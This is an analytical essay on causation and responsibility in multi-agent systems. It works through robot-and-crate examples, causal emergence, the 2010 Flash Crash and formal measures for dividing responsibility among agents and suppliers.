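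Altmann and colleagues fixed both problems without changing the agents' basic design. For agents trained by trial and error, they solved the blocking by sending one agent on a two-step detour, after which both reached their targets in 13 steps. For agents that planned their routes, they penalised crossing some squares more than others, and the average was 16.8 steps. Both types of agent showed the chasing behaviour in 15 of 20 random coin arrangements, and similar changes saved at least four steps on average. These are toy environments, and Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that designers of real systems may not have an accurate F* to start from.

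The crate example also shows a flaw in the formula. Let F be "no platform falls". In variant A, each robot passes the test alone but the three together fail it, so the formula counts the collapse as emergent, even though it is pure accumulation. Altmann and colleagues say that emergent behaviour is not merely a sum of its elements, but the formula does not exclude sums. It identifies failures that designers would miss by testing agents one at a time, whether they come from overloads or interactions.

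### Six agents in a circle

Vega and Nowzari (2025), in *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, argue that emergence depends on the observer. They imagine six agents, evenly spaced, moving around a circle at constant speed. Anyone watching can record every position, but the same positions could come about in four ways:

- The six are parts of one rigid object, like toy ducks fixed to a merry-go-round. There is then only one thing, and no emergence.
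- They are separate objects that outside forces carry along, or that follow paths set in advance. Vega and Nowzari class this as nominal emergence.
- Each has a simple sensor and turns one way if it detects another agent ahead, and the other way if it doesn't. The circle forms through their reactions to each other, so the emergence is weak.
- Each has a controller that someone designed to keep it in a circle, at a set distance from its neighbours. This is also weak emergence.

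Earlier researchers held that whether behaviour counts as emergent depends on the observer's *resolution*, the finest difference the observer can detect, and *scope*, which things the observer counts as part of the system. Vega and Nowzari add the observer's knowledge of the hidden mechanism. Two people who watch the same six agents can disagree about whether emergence occurred because they believe different things about what is inside the agents.

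They conclude that emergence is ultimately subjective, which goes further than the example supports. Whether the agents react to each other is a fact about their controllers, and two observers who had read the code would agree on it. Bedau (2008), in *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?*, likewise locates weak emergence in the causal structure of the parts, which exists whether or not anyone observes it. He accepts, however, that weak emergence is relative to a choice of levels, since someone has to decide what counts as a part and what as the whole. That choice resembles the choice of variables in a causal model.

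The example does show that a record of movements is not enough to determine how the behaviour arose. If three robots were each instructed to use the left-hand platform, they would leave the same trail of crates as the copying robots in variant D. To tell the two cases apart, an investigator needs the robots' policies, or at least a record of what each robot observed before it acted.

### More information in a coarser description

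Erik Hoel and colleagues theorize that a coarse description of a system can carry more causal information than a detailed one, which they call *causal emergence*. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a gas. The motions of its molecules look random, but its temperature and pressure follow exact and simple laws.

Hoel measures causal information by *effective information*, or EI. One imagines setting the system to each of its N possible states equally often, and asks how much knowing the setting reduces uncertainty about the next state. The unit is the bit, which is the information in the result of one fair coin toss. If p(i, j) is the probability that state i leads to state j, then

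EI = (1/N) Σᵢⱼ p(i, j) log₂[N p(i, j) / Σₖ p(k, j)]

A system can be fully predictable and still have an EI of zero. If every state leads to the same next state, the future is certain, but setting the current state makes no difference to it.

Yuan and colleagues illustrate causal emergence with a system of four states. Each of the first three leads at random to any of those three, including itself, and the fourth always leads back to itself.

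| From | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 | To 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Every column adds up to 1, so the denominator in the formula is always 1. The nine entries of 1/3 contribute 1/3 × log₂(4/3) each, or 1.245 in total. The entry for the fourth state contributes log₂ 4 = 2. The sum is 3.245, and dividing by 4 gives 0.81 bits.

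Merging the first three states into one gives a system with two states, each of which always leads to itself. Each state contributes log₂ 2 = 1 bit, so the average is 1 bit. The coarser description scores 0.19 bits more, although it leaves out which of the first three states the system is in. That detail does not help predict which of the three comes next.

Critics object that this measure is neither causal nor emergent, and the arithmetic gives them good grounds for the second objection. Equal weights put the system in the fourth state a quarter of the time when there are four states, but half the time after the merger. The four-state description also gives exactly 1 bit if the fourth state has a weight of one half and each of the others has a weight of one sixth, so the gain comes from changing the weights.

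The result also depends on which states one merges. If one pairs state 1 with state 2 and state 3 with state 4, giving both members of each pair equal weight, EI falls to 0.08 bits. Yuan and colleagues report that some scholars distrust causal claims about coarse descriptions because of this dependence. The way one intervenes on the system also bears on whether the measure is causal. One can put the system into the state that merges 1, 2 and 3 only by putting it into one of those three states, so every intervention on the coarse description is also an intervention on the detailed one.

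Hoel and colleagues answer the worry about merging by choosing the grouping with the highest EI. Yuan and colleagues point out that this requires a single best grouping. They defend equal weights because EI then reflects only how the system works, not how often it was in each state. Comolatti and Hoel have also compared EI with other measures of causation, which combine how far a cause is sufficient for its effect with how far it is necessary. Causal emergence appears with those measures too.

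So the effect isn't specific to one formula, and the grouping need not be arbitrary. But none of these replies explains why equal weights over four states should be compared with equal weights over two, and the example's entire gain depends on that comparison. The objection still leaves room for the more modest claim that a coarse description, such as the total load on a platform, can be better than a detailed one for prediction and control. EI cannot identify the crate that broke the platform, because it averages over every state the system could be in, while the investigator is asking about one run.

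## Why emergent behaviour resists attribution to one action

Among the open problems of multi-agent AI, Hammond and colleagues list the question of who should answer for "harms not caused by any single AI system". The phrase takes it for granted that such harms exist. For single actions, the argument that they do has five steps:

1. A harm is attributable to an action only if the harm depends on that action, given some account of what else would have happened.
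2. An emergent harm comes from a pattern that many different sets of actions would have produced.
3. So changing one action changes nothing, or it changes what every other agent does, or, in an unstable system, it changes everything.
4. Often the only way to learn what would have happened is to run the system again.
5. So nobody can identify a single action as the cause.

The conclusion that emergent behaviour can't be attributed to one action can mean three things. It may mean that no single action caused the harm, in which case an investigator should stop looking for one. It may mean that one action did, but nobody can find out which, although better records might reveal it. Or it may mean that so many actions caused the harm that a list of them would be useless, and the investigator needs a reason to pick some of them out.

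If the harm would have happened even with a different action, it did not depend on that action. When changing the action would have prevented the harm, the harm did depend on it, but probably on thousands of other actions as well.

Step 1 is false if "depends" means passing the but-for test, because the third crate in variant C fails that test. The step is more plausible if we may hold some facts fixed when working out what would otherwise have happened, as the modified Halpern-Pearl definition allows. Theorists who define causation as production would still reject the step, but their view doesn't identify a single action either, since they count every crate that was on the platform as a cause.

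### Redundancy

The surplus crate appears in the trace of variant B, but a surplus may never appear in the trace when agents respond to each other. Suppose each robot's policy is to bring a crate to any platform that has fewer than three, unless another robot is already on its way. If one robot had stayed idle, another would have brought a crate in its place. In the actual run, that other robot was busy elsewhere, and only its policy, not the trace, shows that it was a backup.

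Redundancy of this kind makes the but-for test fail, but an action may still have been a cause. If we hold fixed that the replacement never came, the collapse depends on the crate that did. Redundancy mainly makes the search for causes longer. If 100 agents take 50 actions each, an investigator can test each action individually with 5,000 reruns. If the harm still occurs in every rerun, she has about 12.5 million pairs to test, and then about 21 billion sets of three. Altmann and colleagues describe a similar limit for designers, who can simulate what a set of actions leads to but cannot work backwards from a goal to the right action for each agent.

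Step 2 is also false for some emergent behaviour. The long growth of the R pentomino in the Game of Life is weakly emergent. The pattern starts with two living cells in the top row, two in the middle row, shifted one place to the left, and one below the right-hand cell of the middle pair. Without the bottom cell, the other four become a ring of six cells after two steps and never change again, so the bottom cell is a but-for cause of the long growth. Removing either the top right-hand cell or the left-hand cell of the middle row also cuts the growth short, so at least three of the five starting cells are but-for causes.

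A flock of birds, by contrast, would still be a flock without any one of its members. Step 2 is true of robust patterns like this one, but one has to check whether a given pattern is robust.

### Interaction

Two actions interact when the effect of one depends on the other. In the grid world where two agents block each other in a doorway, walking to the door is harmless if the other agent waits. If either had taken a detour, both would have got through. Both agents' actions are therefore but-for causes, and the causal facts give no reason to attribute the harm to one rather than the other. A rule that the agent on the left goes first would give a reason to choose the action of the agent on the right, but that reason would come from the rule rather than the causal facts.

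Interaction alone gives an investigator two answers instead of one. The difficulty grows when the agents react to each other. To work out what would have happened if one agent had waited, she has to know how the other would have responded, and how the first would have responded to that. Altmann and colleagues trained their agents separately and then put them together, as might happen in a factory that buys agents from different vendors. In such a factory, no single company would know all the policies the calculation requires.

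### Feedback in variant D

With feedback, an action changes what other agents do, and their actions add to its effect. Suppose that the first robot in variant D uses platform 1. Let C1, C2 and C3 be the platform, 1 or 2, that each robot uses, and let F be 1 if a platform falls:

C2 = C1

C3 = C2

F = 1 if C1, C2 and C3 are all the same, otherwise 0

If the third robot had used platform 2, the load on platform 1 would have stopped at 80 kg. If the second robot had used platform 2, the third would have followed it, leaving 40 kg on platform 1 and 80 kg on platform 2. Neither platform would have collapsed in either case, so the second and third robots' choices are each a but-for cause of the collapse.

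If the first robot had used platform 2, the other two would have followed it there, and platform 2 would have fallen. The first robot's choice is therefore not a but-for cause, although it started the pile and was the only choice not copied from another robot.

The modified Halpern-Pearl definition does count it. If one sets C1 to 2 but holds C2 at its actual value of 1, the third robot copies the second. Platform 1 then bears 80 kg and platform 2 bears 40 kg, so neither falls.

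Triantafyllou and colleagues reject the same verdict in their bodyguard and assassin case, which has this structure. Their objection also applies to variant D, since the second robot used platform 1 only because the first robot had. Under their definition, the first robot's choice is not a cause.

The two verdicts are useful for different purposes. The first robot could not have prevented a collapse by choosing differently, which matters when deciding what to change. But its choice still belongs in an explanation of how the pile formed, because it was part of the process that put those three crates on that platform.

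Whether the first robot's choice is a cause also depends on which outcome counts as the harm. If the collapse of platform 1 counts as the harm, perhaps because a worker was standing under it, then the first robot's choice is a but-for cause. If the robot had used platform 2, nothing would have landed on platform 1.

| Choice of platform 1 rather than 2 | "A platform collapses": but-for test | "A platform collapses": modified Halpern-Pearl | "A platform collapses": Triantafyllou and colleagues | "Platform 1 collapses": but-for test |
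|---|---|---|---|---|
| First robot | not a cause | cause | not a cause | cause |
| Second robot | cause | cause | cause | cause |
| Third robot | cause | cause | cause | cause |

These verdicts concern where each robot put its crate. If the alternative is placing no crate at all, all three actions are but-for causes of the collapse, as in variant A.

Adding more robots to the chain brings variant D closer to what step 3 describes. With four robots, only the third one's choice is a but-for cause of a collapse. If the second had switched platforms, the third and fourth would have followed it and overloaded platform 2. The fourth robot's choice comes too late, because platform 1 has already fallen. With five robots, no single choice is a but-for cause, because whichever robot switches, one of the platforms still ends up with at least three crates.

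Even then, the modified Halpern-Pearl definition identifies the first three robots' choices as causes, provided the model includes the fact that the later crates landed on wreckage. But because of the copying, no single robot could have prevented a collapse by choosing the other platform.

### Sensitivity to small differences

In an unstable system, small differences between two runs grow until the runs have little in common. A difference of one millionth that doubles at every step exceeds one half after 19 steps. Hammond and colleagues count such chaos, feedback loops and sudden changes of phase among the "destabilising dynamics" of agents that adapt to each other.

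Instability causes the opposite problem to redundancy, which is that too many actions pass the but-for test. Suppose two delivery robots collide in the afternoon. If one of them had paused for a tenth of a second that morning, it would have met other robots at slightly different moments all day, and this collision would not have happened. The same may be true of almost every earlier action by every robot in the building, so thousands of actions may count as causes of the collision.

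Most of those thousands of actions are no help in preventing future collisions, because a morning pause is as likely to cause a collision on another day as to avert one. An investigator can discard such actions by keeping only those that made a collision more likely, given how robots usually move. Whether an action did so is a question about general causation, which the investigator must answer anyway to prevent future collisions.

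Whether changing one action would change the outcome also depends on how precisely the outcome is described. In the same system, the exact moment of a collision may depend on everything that happened earlier, while the fact that robots collide at one crossing about once a week may depend on the floor plan and not on any single action.

### When one has to run it again

For weakly emergent behaviour, step 4 is true by definition, because simulation is the only way to derive the behaviour. Step 4 does not apply to variant D, where anyone can work out the alternatives in their head. Even when simulation is necessary, the answer can still be knowable. For example, running the R pentomino without its bottom cell gives the answer in two steps.

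A rerun is unreliable when it cannot reproduce the original conditions. If differences double at every step, predicting ten steps further requires starting values about a thousand times as precise. Although a program can store its own state exactly, it can't store the people and websites its agents dealt with.

Chance makes attribution harder, since causal models that fit the same probabilities can give different answers about a single run. To get definite answers in their card-game experiments, Triantafyllou and colleagues assumed a Gumbel-Max model, a class that rules out one type of unintuitive answer. The assumption is reasonable, but no number of reruns could confirm it.

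Step 4 therefore supports only the conclusion that the cause may be unknown. If a program draws its random numbers from a recorded seed, there is a fact about what it would have done, even when nobody can find it out.

### Whether the pattern leaves anything for the parts to do

In variant D, one might say that the pile-up caused the collapse and that no robot's action did. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim's *exclusion argument* is a challenge to claims of this kind. Kim directed it at the view that mental states are distinct from brain states and yet cause behaviour. Applied to the platform, it goes like this:

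- The positions and weights of the individual crates were enough to cause the collapse.
- The pile-up is not identical to those positions, although they determine it. The same pile-up could have formed on the other platform.
- An effect does not have two separate sufficient causes, except in cases of overdetermination, such as two assassins firing at once.
- So the pile-up itself caused nothing.

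If this is right, emergence cannot stop the individual actions from being causes, because all causation happens among the parts. That would help an investigator who wants to name an action as a cause, but she would have to name the actions of all three robots.

But crates have parts too. If the same reasoning applied at every level, only atoms would cause anything, and no robot's action would. Kim denied that it applies at every level. He held that an object's total mass, for example, gives it causal powers that none of its parts has. But the load on the platform is a total mass, so by his own account exclusion should not apply to it.

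Causal models suggest another reason to doubt that the load and the crates compete as causes. To show that the load has no effect, one would have to change it while keeping every crate in place, which is impossible.

Stephen Yablo answers the exclusion argument by saying that causes should be *proportionate* to their effects, with enough detail to account for the effect and no more. He imagined a pigeon, trained to peck at anything red, that pecks at a scarlet triangle. The triangle's being red is a better candidate for the cause than its being scarlet, because the pigeon would have pecked at a crimson triangle too.

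By this standard, the proportionate cause of a platform's collapse in variant D is that all three robots used the same platform. Saying that they all used platform 1 is too specific, because platform 2 would also have collapsed if all three had used it. One robot's choice is not enough, because it would have been harmless if the others had gone elsewhere. If the outcome is the collapse of platform 1 in particular, the proportionate cause is that all three robots used platform 1.

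Proportionality gives the best defence of the idea that no single action caused an emergent harm, because the harm matches a relation between actions, not any one of them. But proportionality only ranks descriptions of a cause, so it doesn't show that the third robot's choice played no causal role. The pile-up wouldn't have happened without that choice, so one can cite both the choice and the relation as causes without contradiction.

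Harms that are not emergent can also have several causes. A road accident depends on many things, but people may still call the drunk driver "the cause" because his behaviour was the abnormal part. Picking out one action this way is much harder when every agent was following its usual rule.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about twenty minutes, with no news to explain it. The Dow Jones index lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes, according to Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture went from $39.98 to one cent and back to $39.51 in four minutes. Many small investors had standing orders to sell if prices dropped, and some of those orders went through at extremely low prices.

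*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by the staffs of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission and Securities and Exchange Commission, focuses on one order for E-mini contracts. The value of these contracts follows the S&P 500 share index. At 2:32 p.m., in an already nervous market, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 of them, worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or how long the sale took.

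Traders known as intermediaries buy from sellers and soon sell on to someone else. Many of them are *high-frequency traders*, whose programs trade in fractions of a second. They absorbed the first sales and then began to sell as well. When prices were near their lowest, they were mostly trading with each other. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes a passage of the report saying that they traded over 27,000 contracts between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This trading affected the selling program because, for every 10,000 contracts that changed hands, it aimed to sell another 900 in the following minute, even if traders were passing the same few contracts back and forth.

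Meanwhile, standing offers to buy the E-mini fell from about 100,000 contracts in the morning to 15,000 by 2:40 and 1,000 about four minutes later. These figures come from the investigation and appear in *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* by Berman (2010), who had worked on the investigation as an SEC adviser. The individual sales of the large order didn't match the price movements. Berman explained that the order changed how other traders behaved, and that the effect took a few minutes to spread.

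The share market then had its own crisis. Traders told investigators that they had pulled out because prices were moving too fast, they had reached their risk limits, or they suspected their data was wrong. Withdrawing was prudent for each firm. Prices would probably have fallen even if any one firm had stayed, so this stage looks like redundancy, in which no single withdrawal was decisive.

People read the report in opposite ways. CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton, in *Crash Cart* (2010), took it to show that "there was no one culprit", whereas WatersTechnology's *SEC-CFTC Find Flash-Crash Smoking Gun* reported that regulators had traced the crash to a single trade. Both readings are consistent with the order being a but-for cause that needed other conditions to produce the crash. The order was also the abnormal event of the afternoon, since it produced the largest one-day change in any trader's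 E-mini position that year. This makes it the natural choice for "the cause", but it is not evidence that the market would have stayed stable without it.

### The traders who behaved as usual

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied the high-frequency traders using records that identified the account on each side of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May. They sorted accounts by how they had traded on the first three days, then compared, second by second, how each group's holdings moved with the price. They found no significant change in the high-frequency traders' overall pattern as prices fell on 6 May, while the slower intermediaries, which they call market makers, did change theirs. The two groups together never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed an order for 75,000.

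Earlier versions of the study put the causal claim differently. In a 2011 draft, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse. In a 2014 revision, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues wrote that these traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it". That distinction is hard to maintain under the Halpern-Pearl definition, because if the size of the fall depended on the traders' contribution, that contribution was a cause of the market falling that far.

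The high-frequency traders' unchanged pattern doesn't rule them out as a cause either. The study compares their behaviour on 6 May with their behaviour earlier in the week, but finding out whether they caused anything requires comparing what they did with something else they could have done, such as buying and holding. The robots in variant D also follow the same rule every day.

Their ordinary rule could well have sped up the fall. On the three calm days, these traders made about 34% of the sales in which the seller accepted a standing offer to buy. In the last 100 contracts before the price dropped to the next level, their share rose to 55%. They did much the same on 6 May. Selling just ahead of a drop costs slower traders a little on a calm day, but it could do far more damage when buyers are disappearing.

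### The case against Navinder Sarao

In 2015, the CFTC and the US Department of Justice accused Navinder Sarao, who traded from London, of contributing materially to the crash. They alleged *spoofing*, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. Sarao had repeatedly placed large sell orders at prices too far above the market to be filled immediately. The government's experts argued that a build-up of such orders significantly affects later prices. Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to wire fraud and spoofing, but neither offence requires proof that he caused a crash.

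Writing before the plea, Aldrich and colleagues tested the causal claim using millisecond data on every E-mini order within ten price levels of the market. Sell orders far from the market price did build up in the hour before the crash, which fits the allegations. But across several sample days, they found either no relationship or a tiny one between such build-ups and later prices. They concluded that Sarao's trading was probably not a but-for cause of the crash. They also argued that even if it was, no one, including Sarao, could have foreseen the effect, which bears on blame rather than causation.

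They support the regulators' explanation instead. In their simulation, a large sell order in conditions like those of 6 May can produce a crash without any news. This makes it plausible that the order and the conditions together were sufficient to cause the crash, but it doesn't show that the order was necessary. They also accept that their model is not the only possible explanation.

### Whether the claims conflict

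Most of these claims are compatible. The sell order could have triggered the fall while high-frequency traders deepened it by following their usual rules. A crash can also have more than one but-for cause, so the order's role does not exclude Sarao as a cause. The claims conflict on the factual question of whether orders far from the market price move prices. Aldrich and colleagues have the fuller data on this, but they concede that nobody can now rule out that some trading programs were watching for distant orders and pulled out because of them.

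The sell order may well have been a but-for cause of the Flash Crash, so the crash gives little support to the conclusion that no single action caused it. It gives much more support to the conclusion that the cause cannot be known. Aldrich and colleagues point out that nobody can repeat the afternoon and that analysts have no access to the programs that were trading. The SEC took about three months just to assemble the share-market records, and Berman's team then worked minute by minute, whereas Aldrich and colleagues believe the analysis must cover every millisecond.

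There may also be too many possible causes to single one out. If the market was close to a critical point, any of millions of actions that day, including Sarao's, could have set off a collapse. This is a conjecture, and it doesn't fit every stressed day. On 9 August 2011, the exchange that runs the E-mini market handled a record volume of messages in similarly tense conditions, and no such crash followed. If the conjecture is right, attribution depends on which outcome is being explained. The crash that began at about 2:42 may have depended on the sell order, but whether any crash happened that week may not have depended on a particular order.

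The closest thing to an experiment came at 2:45:28, when an automatic safeguard stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices stabilised as soon as trading resumed. The pause affected every trader at once, and nobody had to identify the order responsible first. Whether the pause caused the recovery is disputed, though. Aldrich and colleagues noticed that public reports of trades in a fund tracking the same index had been increasingly delayed since about the start of the crash. Shortly after the pause, the delay reached 90 seconds and the system began to label those reports as late, which Aldrich and colleagues suggest may have restored traders' confidence. According to Berman's interviews, some firms had noticed delays in the public data, but most of those supplying offers to buy and sell shares took their prices directly from the exchanges, so the pause is the more likely explanation.

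## Dividing a harm among many actions

When several actions cause a harm together, an investigator may want to assign each a share of the harm instead of choosing one as the cause. The definitions of cause in the earlier sections can't supply these shares because they only sort actions into causes and non-causes. Researchers have proposed several measures of these shares, but they give different results even in a simple case like the crates on a platform.

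### How close an action came to being decisive

In 2004 Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed the *degree of responsibility* in *Responsibility and blame*. Despite its name, it is a causal measure, not a moral one. It equals 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on the action. If no such changes exist, the degree is 0.

In variant A the collapse depends on each crate, so N is 0 and each robot's degree is 1, for a total of 3. In variant B the collapse depends on a robot's crate only once another robot's crate is removed, so N is 1 and each robot's degree is 1/2, for a total of 2. In variant C the first three robots have a degree of 1 and the fourth has 0, because holding a fact at its actual value doesn't count as a change.

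Halpern points out in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) that degrees of responsibility do not behave like probabilities. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five voters have to switch before any other vote is critical, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If the candidate wins by 6 to 5, each of the six who voted for the winner has a degree of 1.

He also calls the formula naive and suggests that 1/2ᴺ may sometimes fit intuition better. The choice matters when there are many more actions than the harm requires. If 100 robots each load a crate onto a platform that collapses under the weight of 60, one must remove 40 other crates before the collapse depends on any given one. The original formula gives each robot 1/41 and the alternative gives less than a trillionth, and nothing about the platform favours either figure.

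There is some evidence that people judge groups in a similar way. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes a game in which players counted triangles and then rated each player's responsibility for the outcome. The psychologists Gerstenberg and Lagnado found that a model based on Chockler and Halpern's degree predicted the ratings better than either a plain but-for model or a model based on how far off each player's count was. For engineers, the degree measures how much a system depends on a single part. Chockler and Halpern recommend that no component of a fault-tolerant system have a high degree. Audita, a system for tracing failures in multi-agent AI, also uses these degrees.

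One drawback is that an agent can lower its degree of responsibility by doing more harm. If an assassin puts one lethal dose in a drink, that act has a degree of 1. If he adds a second lethal dose, each act drops to 1/2. Triantafyllou and colleagues proposed a family of measures under which an agent can't reduce its responsibility by increasing the number of its own actions that would have to change. These measures also account for how many causes an agent takes part in. The degrees also depend on the underlying definition of cause. When the researchers removed the causes that broke their conditions in the simulated card games, the largest total change in the agents' degrees ranged from 50% to 112%, depending on the measure.

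### Shares that always add up

The *Shapley value*, from cooperative game theory, divides a single total among the players. To apply it to the platform, one lists every order in which the robots could place their crates and notes whose crate tips the platform in each. A robot's share is the fraction of orders in which its crate tips the platform. Variant A has six orders, and each robot comes last in two of them, so each gets 1/3. Variant B has 24, and each robot comes third in six, so each gets 1/4.

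| Variant | Degree of responsibility | Sum | Shapley value | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 for each of three | 3 | 1/3 each | 1 |
| B | 1/2 for each of four | 2 | 1/4 each | 1 |
| C | 1 for the first three, 0 for the fourth | 3 | 1/4 each | 1 |

The degree of responsibility measures how close an action came to deciding the outcome, while the Shapley value is a robot's share of a loss that has to be split. Confusing the two could lead to overpayment. If each robot's owner in variant A paid an injured worker his loss multiplied by that robot's degree of responsibility, he would receive three times his loss.

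Variant C shows that the Shapley value ignores whether a crate landed before or after the platform broke. Any three of the four crates would have broken the platform, so the fourth robot gets a quarter of the collapse even though its crate landed on wreckage. One can avoid this by holding fixed the fact that the fourth crate never landed on a standing platform, which gives the first three robots 1/3 each. But that step comes from the Halpern-Pearl definition, since the Shapley value only divides the harm among contributions one has already decided to count.

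The shares needn't match the size of the contributions either. In Halpern's river example, company A dumps 100 kg of pollutant and company B dumps 60 kg. If it takes 120 kg to kill the fish, each company is assigned half the harm, because both contributions are needed. If it takes 80 kg, A is assigned all of it, because only A's pollutant is enough to kill the fish by itself.

Stecher and Baumgärtner (2024), in *Quantifying agents’ causal responsibility in dynamical systems*, call sums above one overattribution and try to avoid them. They accept, however, that such sums may be desirable in criminal law. If several assassins shoot a victim at the same moment, the law holds each of them fully responsible for the death.

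### Shares that change over time

Stecher and Baumgärtner are interested in systems that keep moving after someone has acted on them, such as fisheries and the climate. Let xᵃ be the state at some later time and x the state that would have existed at that time without the action. In a system without chance, the agent's responsibility for the later state is

R = |xᵃ − x| / max{xᵃ, x}

The rest, 1 − R, goes to "nature", meaning everything the system would have done by itself.

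Suppose a fish stock of 40 would grow towards a maximum of 80, at a rate of 5% a year when the stock is small. A company catches half the fish, leaving 20. Its responsibility for the size of the stock is 0.5 on the first day. The stock then approaches 80, as it would have without the catch, so the company's responsibility falls to about 0.13 after 50 years and 0.01 after 100. But if a stock below 30 cannot recover, the same catch leads to extinction, and the company's responsibility rises towards 1. If the company instead damages the habitat, lowering the maximum to 60, its responsibility starts at 0 and approaches 0.25.

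For systems with an element of chance, Stecher and Baumgärtner multiply R by the fraction of the state's final probability that the action added. Raising the probability from 0.1 to 0.4 adds 0.3 of the final 0.4, so the factor is 0.75. Raising it from 0.6 to 0.9 also adds 0.3, but the factor is about 0.33 because the final probability is higher. If the action made the state no more likely, the factor is 0.

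The measure shows that a question such as "How responsible is the company?" has no answer until someone specifies a date. But it is still a but-for comparison, so it fails in cases of preemption. If one treats the other robots in variant C as part of nature, the third robot is fully responsible for the platform being down when its crate lands. One turn later its responsibility is zero, because the fourth crate would have broken the platform anyway.

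The formula also requires a scale with a true zero. Warming a room from 20 to 30 degrees Celsius gives an R of 1/3, but the same temperatures in kelvins give about 0.03. Stecher and Baumgärtner's general results, which they call well-founded conjectures, cover only a single agent acting once in a system without cyclical or chaotic behaviour. That leaves out most of the systems in the previous section. For agents who act in turn, they suggest treating each agent separately and including the earlier actions in the baseline. They regard an extension to many agents as a considerable challenge.

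### Splitting the bill between suppliers

The parts of a self-driving car may come from several suppliers. *Causal Liability in Autonomous Systems* (Aryan, Chockler and Mousavi, 2026) proposes a formula that the manufacturer and its suppliers can write into their contracts to divide liability when the car fails. Each component has a specification (what it should do) and an implementation (what it actually does). *Fixing* a component means replacing its implementation with its specification in a model of the car. A set of components causes a failure if fixing all of them prevents the failure but fixing only some of them doesn't.

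In one of their examples, a car should brake with a force of 110 but brakes with 420, and a force of 250 or more counts as a failure. Three inputs are wrong (the speedometer, the radar and a braking coefficient), and the component that calculates the final force adds another error. Fixing only the speedometer or only the radar lowers the force to 380, and fixing only the coefficient leaves it at 420. Fixing any two of the three inputs brings the force below 250, so each pair is a cause.

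The formula measures how much of the failure remains when one fixes everything in a pair except the component in question:

- Speedometer: 130 over the limit if one fixes the radar, 170 if one fixes the coefficient. The average is 150.
- Radar: also 150, by the same reasoning.
- Coefficient: 130 in both cases.

Dividing by the total of 430 gives shares of about 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30. The component that calculates the final force gets a share of zero, because its error of 10 never changes whether the force exceeds the limit.

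To keep the work manageable, the method considers only causal sets of up to k components. If k is 1, it finds no cause in variant B, where saving the platform requires removing two crates. If k is 2 and the specification is that no robot places a crate, it gives each robot 1/4, the same as the Shapley value.

Aryan and colleagues therefore looked for a way to tell in advance how large k has to be. They call two components *causally non-interacting* if no minimal cause of the failure contains both. A sufficient condition is that the failure requires several conditions to hold at once and that these conditions concern different variables. Suppose a car crashes only if its braking system fails to stop it and its lane-changing system fails to steer it clear. Each system has three components. Repairing either system prevents the crash, so one can search each system separately, for sets of up to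 three components instead of six.

As stated, the condition concerns only the formula for the failure, and it seems to need the assumption that neither system provides input to the other. Suppose the lane-changing system also uses the braking system's radar, and that its own sensor, the radar and the brake controller are all faulty. Fixing both the sensor and the radar would prevent the failure by letting the car change lanes, but fixing only one of them would not. The sensor and the radar are therefore a minimal cause with a component from each system.

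Aryan and colleagues generated random linear systems of 5 to 14 components, with 1,000 cases for each size and each k from 1 to 3, and compared the shares from their method with Shapley values. The two methods agreed exactly in at least three quarters of cases. They counted a difference as large when the gaps between the two sets of shares totalled more than 0.4, out of a possible 2. Large differences occurred in at most 7.3% of cases for any size of system when k was 3, but in up to 18.3% when k was 2. Aryan and colleagues call these percentages p-values and conclude that there is no significant difference, but the percentages are only the proportion of cases with a large gap, not p-values in the statistical sense. Their method was also much faster on large systems, because the time to calculate Shapley values grows exponentially with the number of components.

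The results show that one convention approximates another with little computation, but not that either charges suppliers the right amount. The random failures also all required several conditions to hold at once, so preventing any one condition was enough to prevent the failure. This tends to keep causal sets small.

A bigger obstacle for emergent harms is that, as Aryan and colleagues prove, a component that meets its specification is never part of a cause. The two agents that blocked each other in Altmann and colleagues' doorway may both have done exactly what their designers specified. In that case, there is no faulty component to which the formula can attribute the harm. The flaw would be in the specifications, and Aryan and colleagues leave manufacturers' design flaws for future work.

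### A theorem about missing responsibility

Philosophers have argued since 2004 that machines that learn can create a "responsibility gap", in which nobody can properly answer for what the machines do. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in the preprint *The Accountability Horizon*, claim to have proved a similar result for groups of people and AI agents, which they call the Accountability Incompleteness Theorem. They call a division of responsibility legitimate if it satisfies four axioms. In these axioms, ρᵢ is agent i's share of responsibility for an outcome, and κᵢ is the probability of that outcome given the agent's action and what it knew when it acted.

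1. *Attributability*: ρᵢ is above 0 only if changing agent i's action changes the probability of the outcome.
2. *Foreseeability*: ρᵢ ≤ κᵢ, so no agent's share exceeds the probability it could have given the outcome.
3. *Non-vacuity*: at least one agent's share reaches some fixed minimum above 0.
4. *Completeness*: the shares add up to 1.

They measure an AI agent's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1. One is how often it acts outside what its human supervisor would approve, and the other is how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. Let Λ be the lowest result for any AI agent that takes part in a feedback loop with a human, and let n be the number of agents in the smallest such loop. According to the theorem, no assignment satisfies all four axioms if

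Λ > 1 − 1/n

The proof starts from an outcome that only the agents in the loop can affect, so by attributability only they can have shares in it. By a lemma, none of them can give this outcome a probability above 1 − Λ. Foreseeability then limits each share to at most 1 − Λ, so the n shares add up to at most n(1 − Λ). When Λ is above the threshold, this total is less than 1, which contradicts completeness. The contradiction does not depend on non-vacuity.

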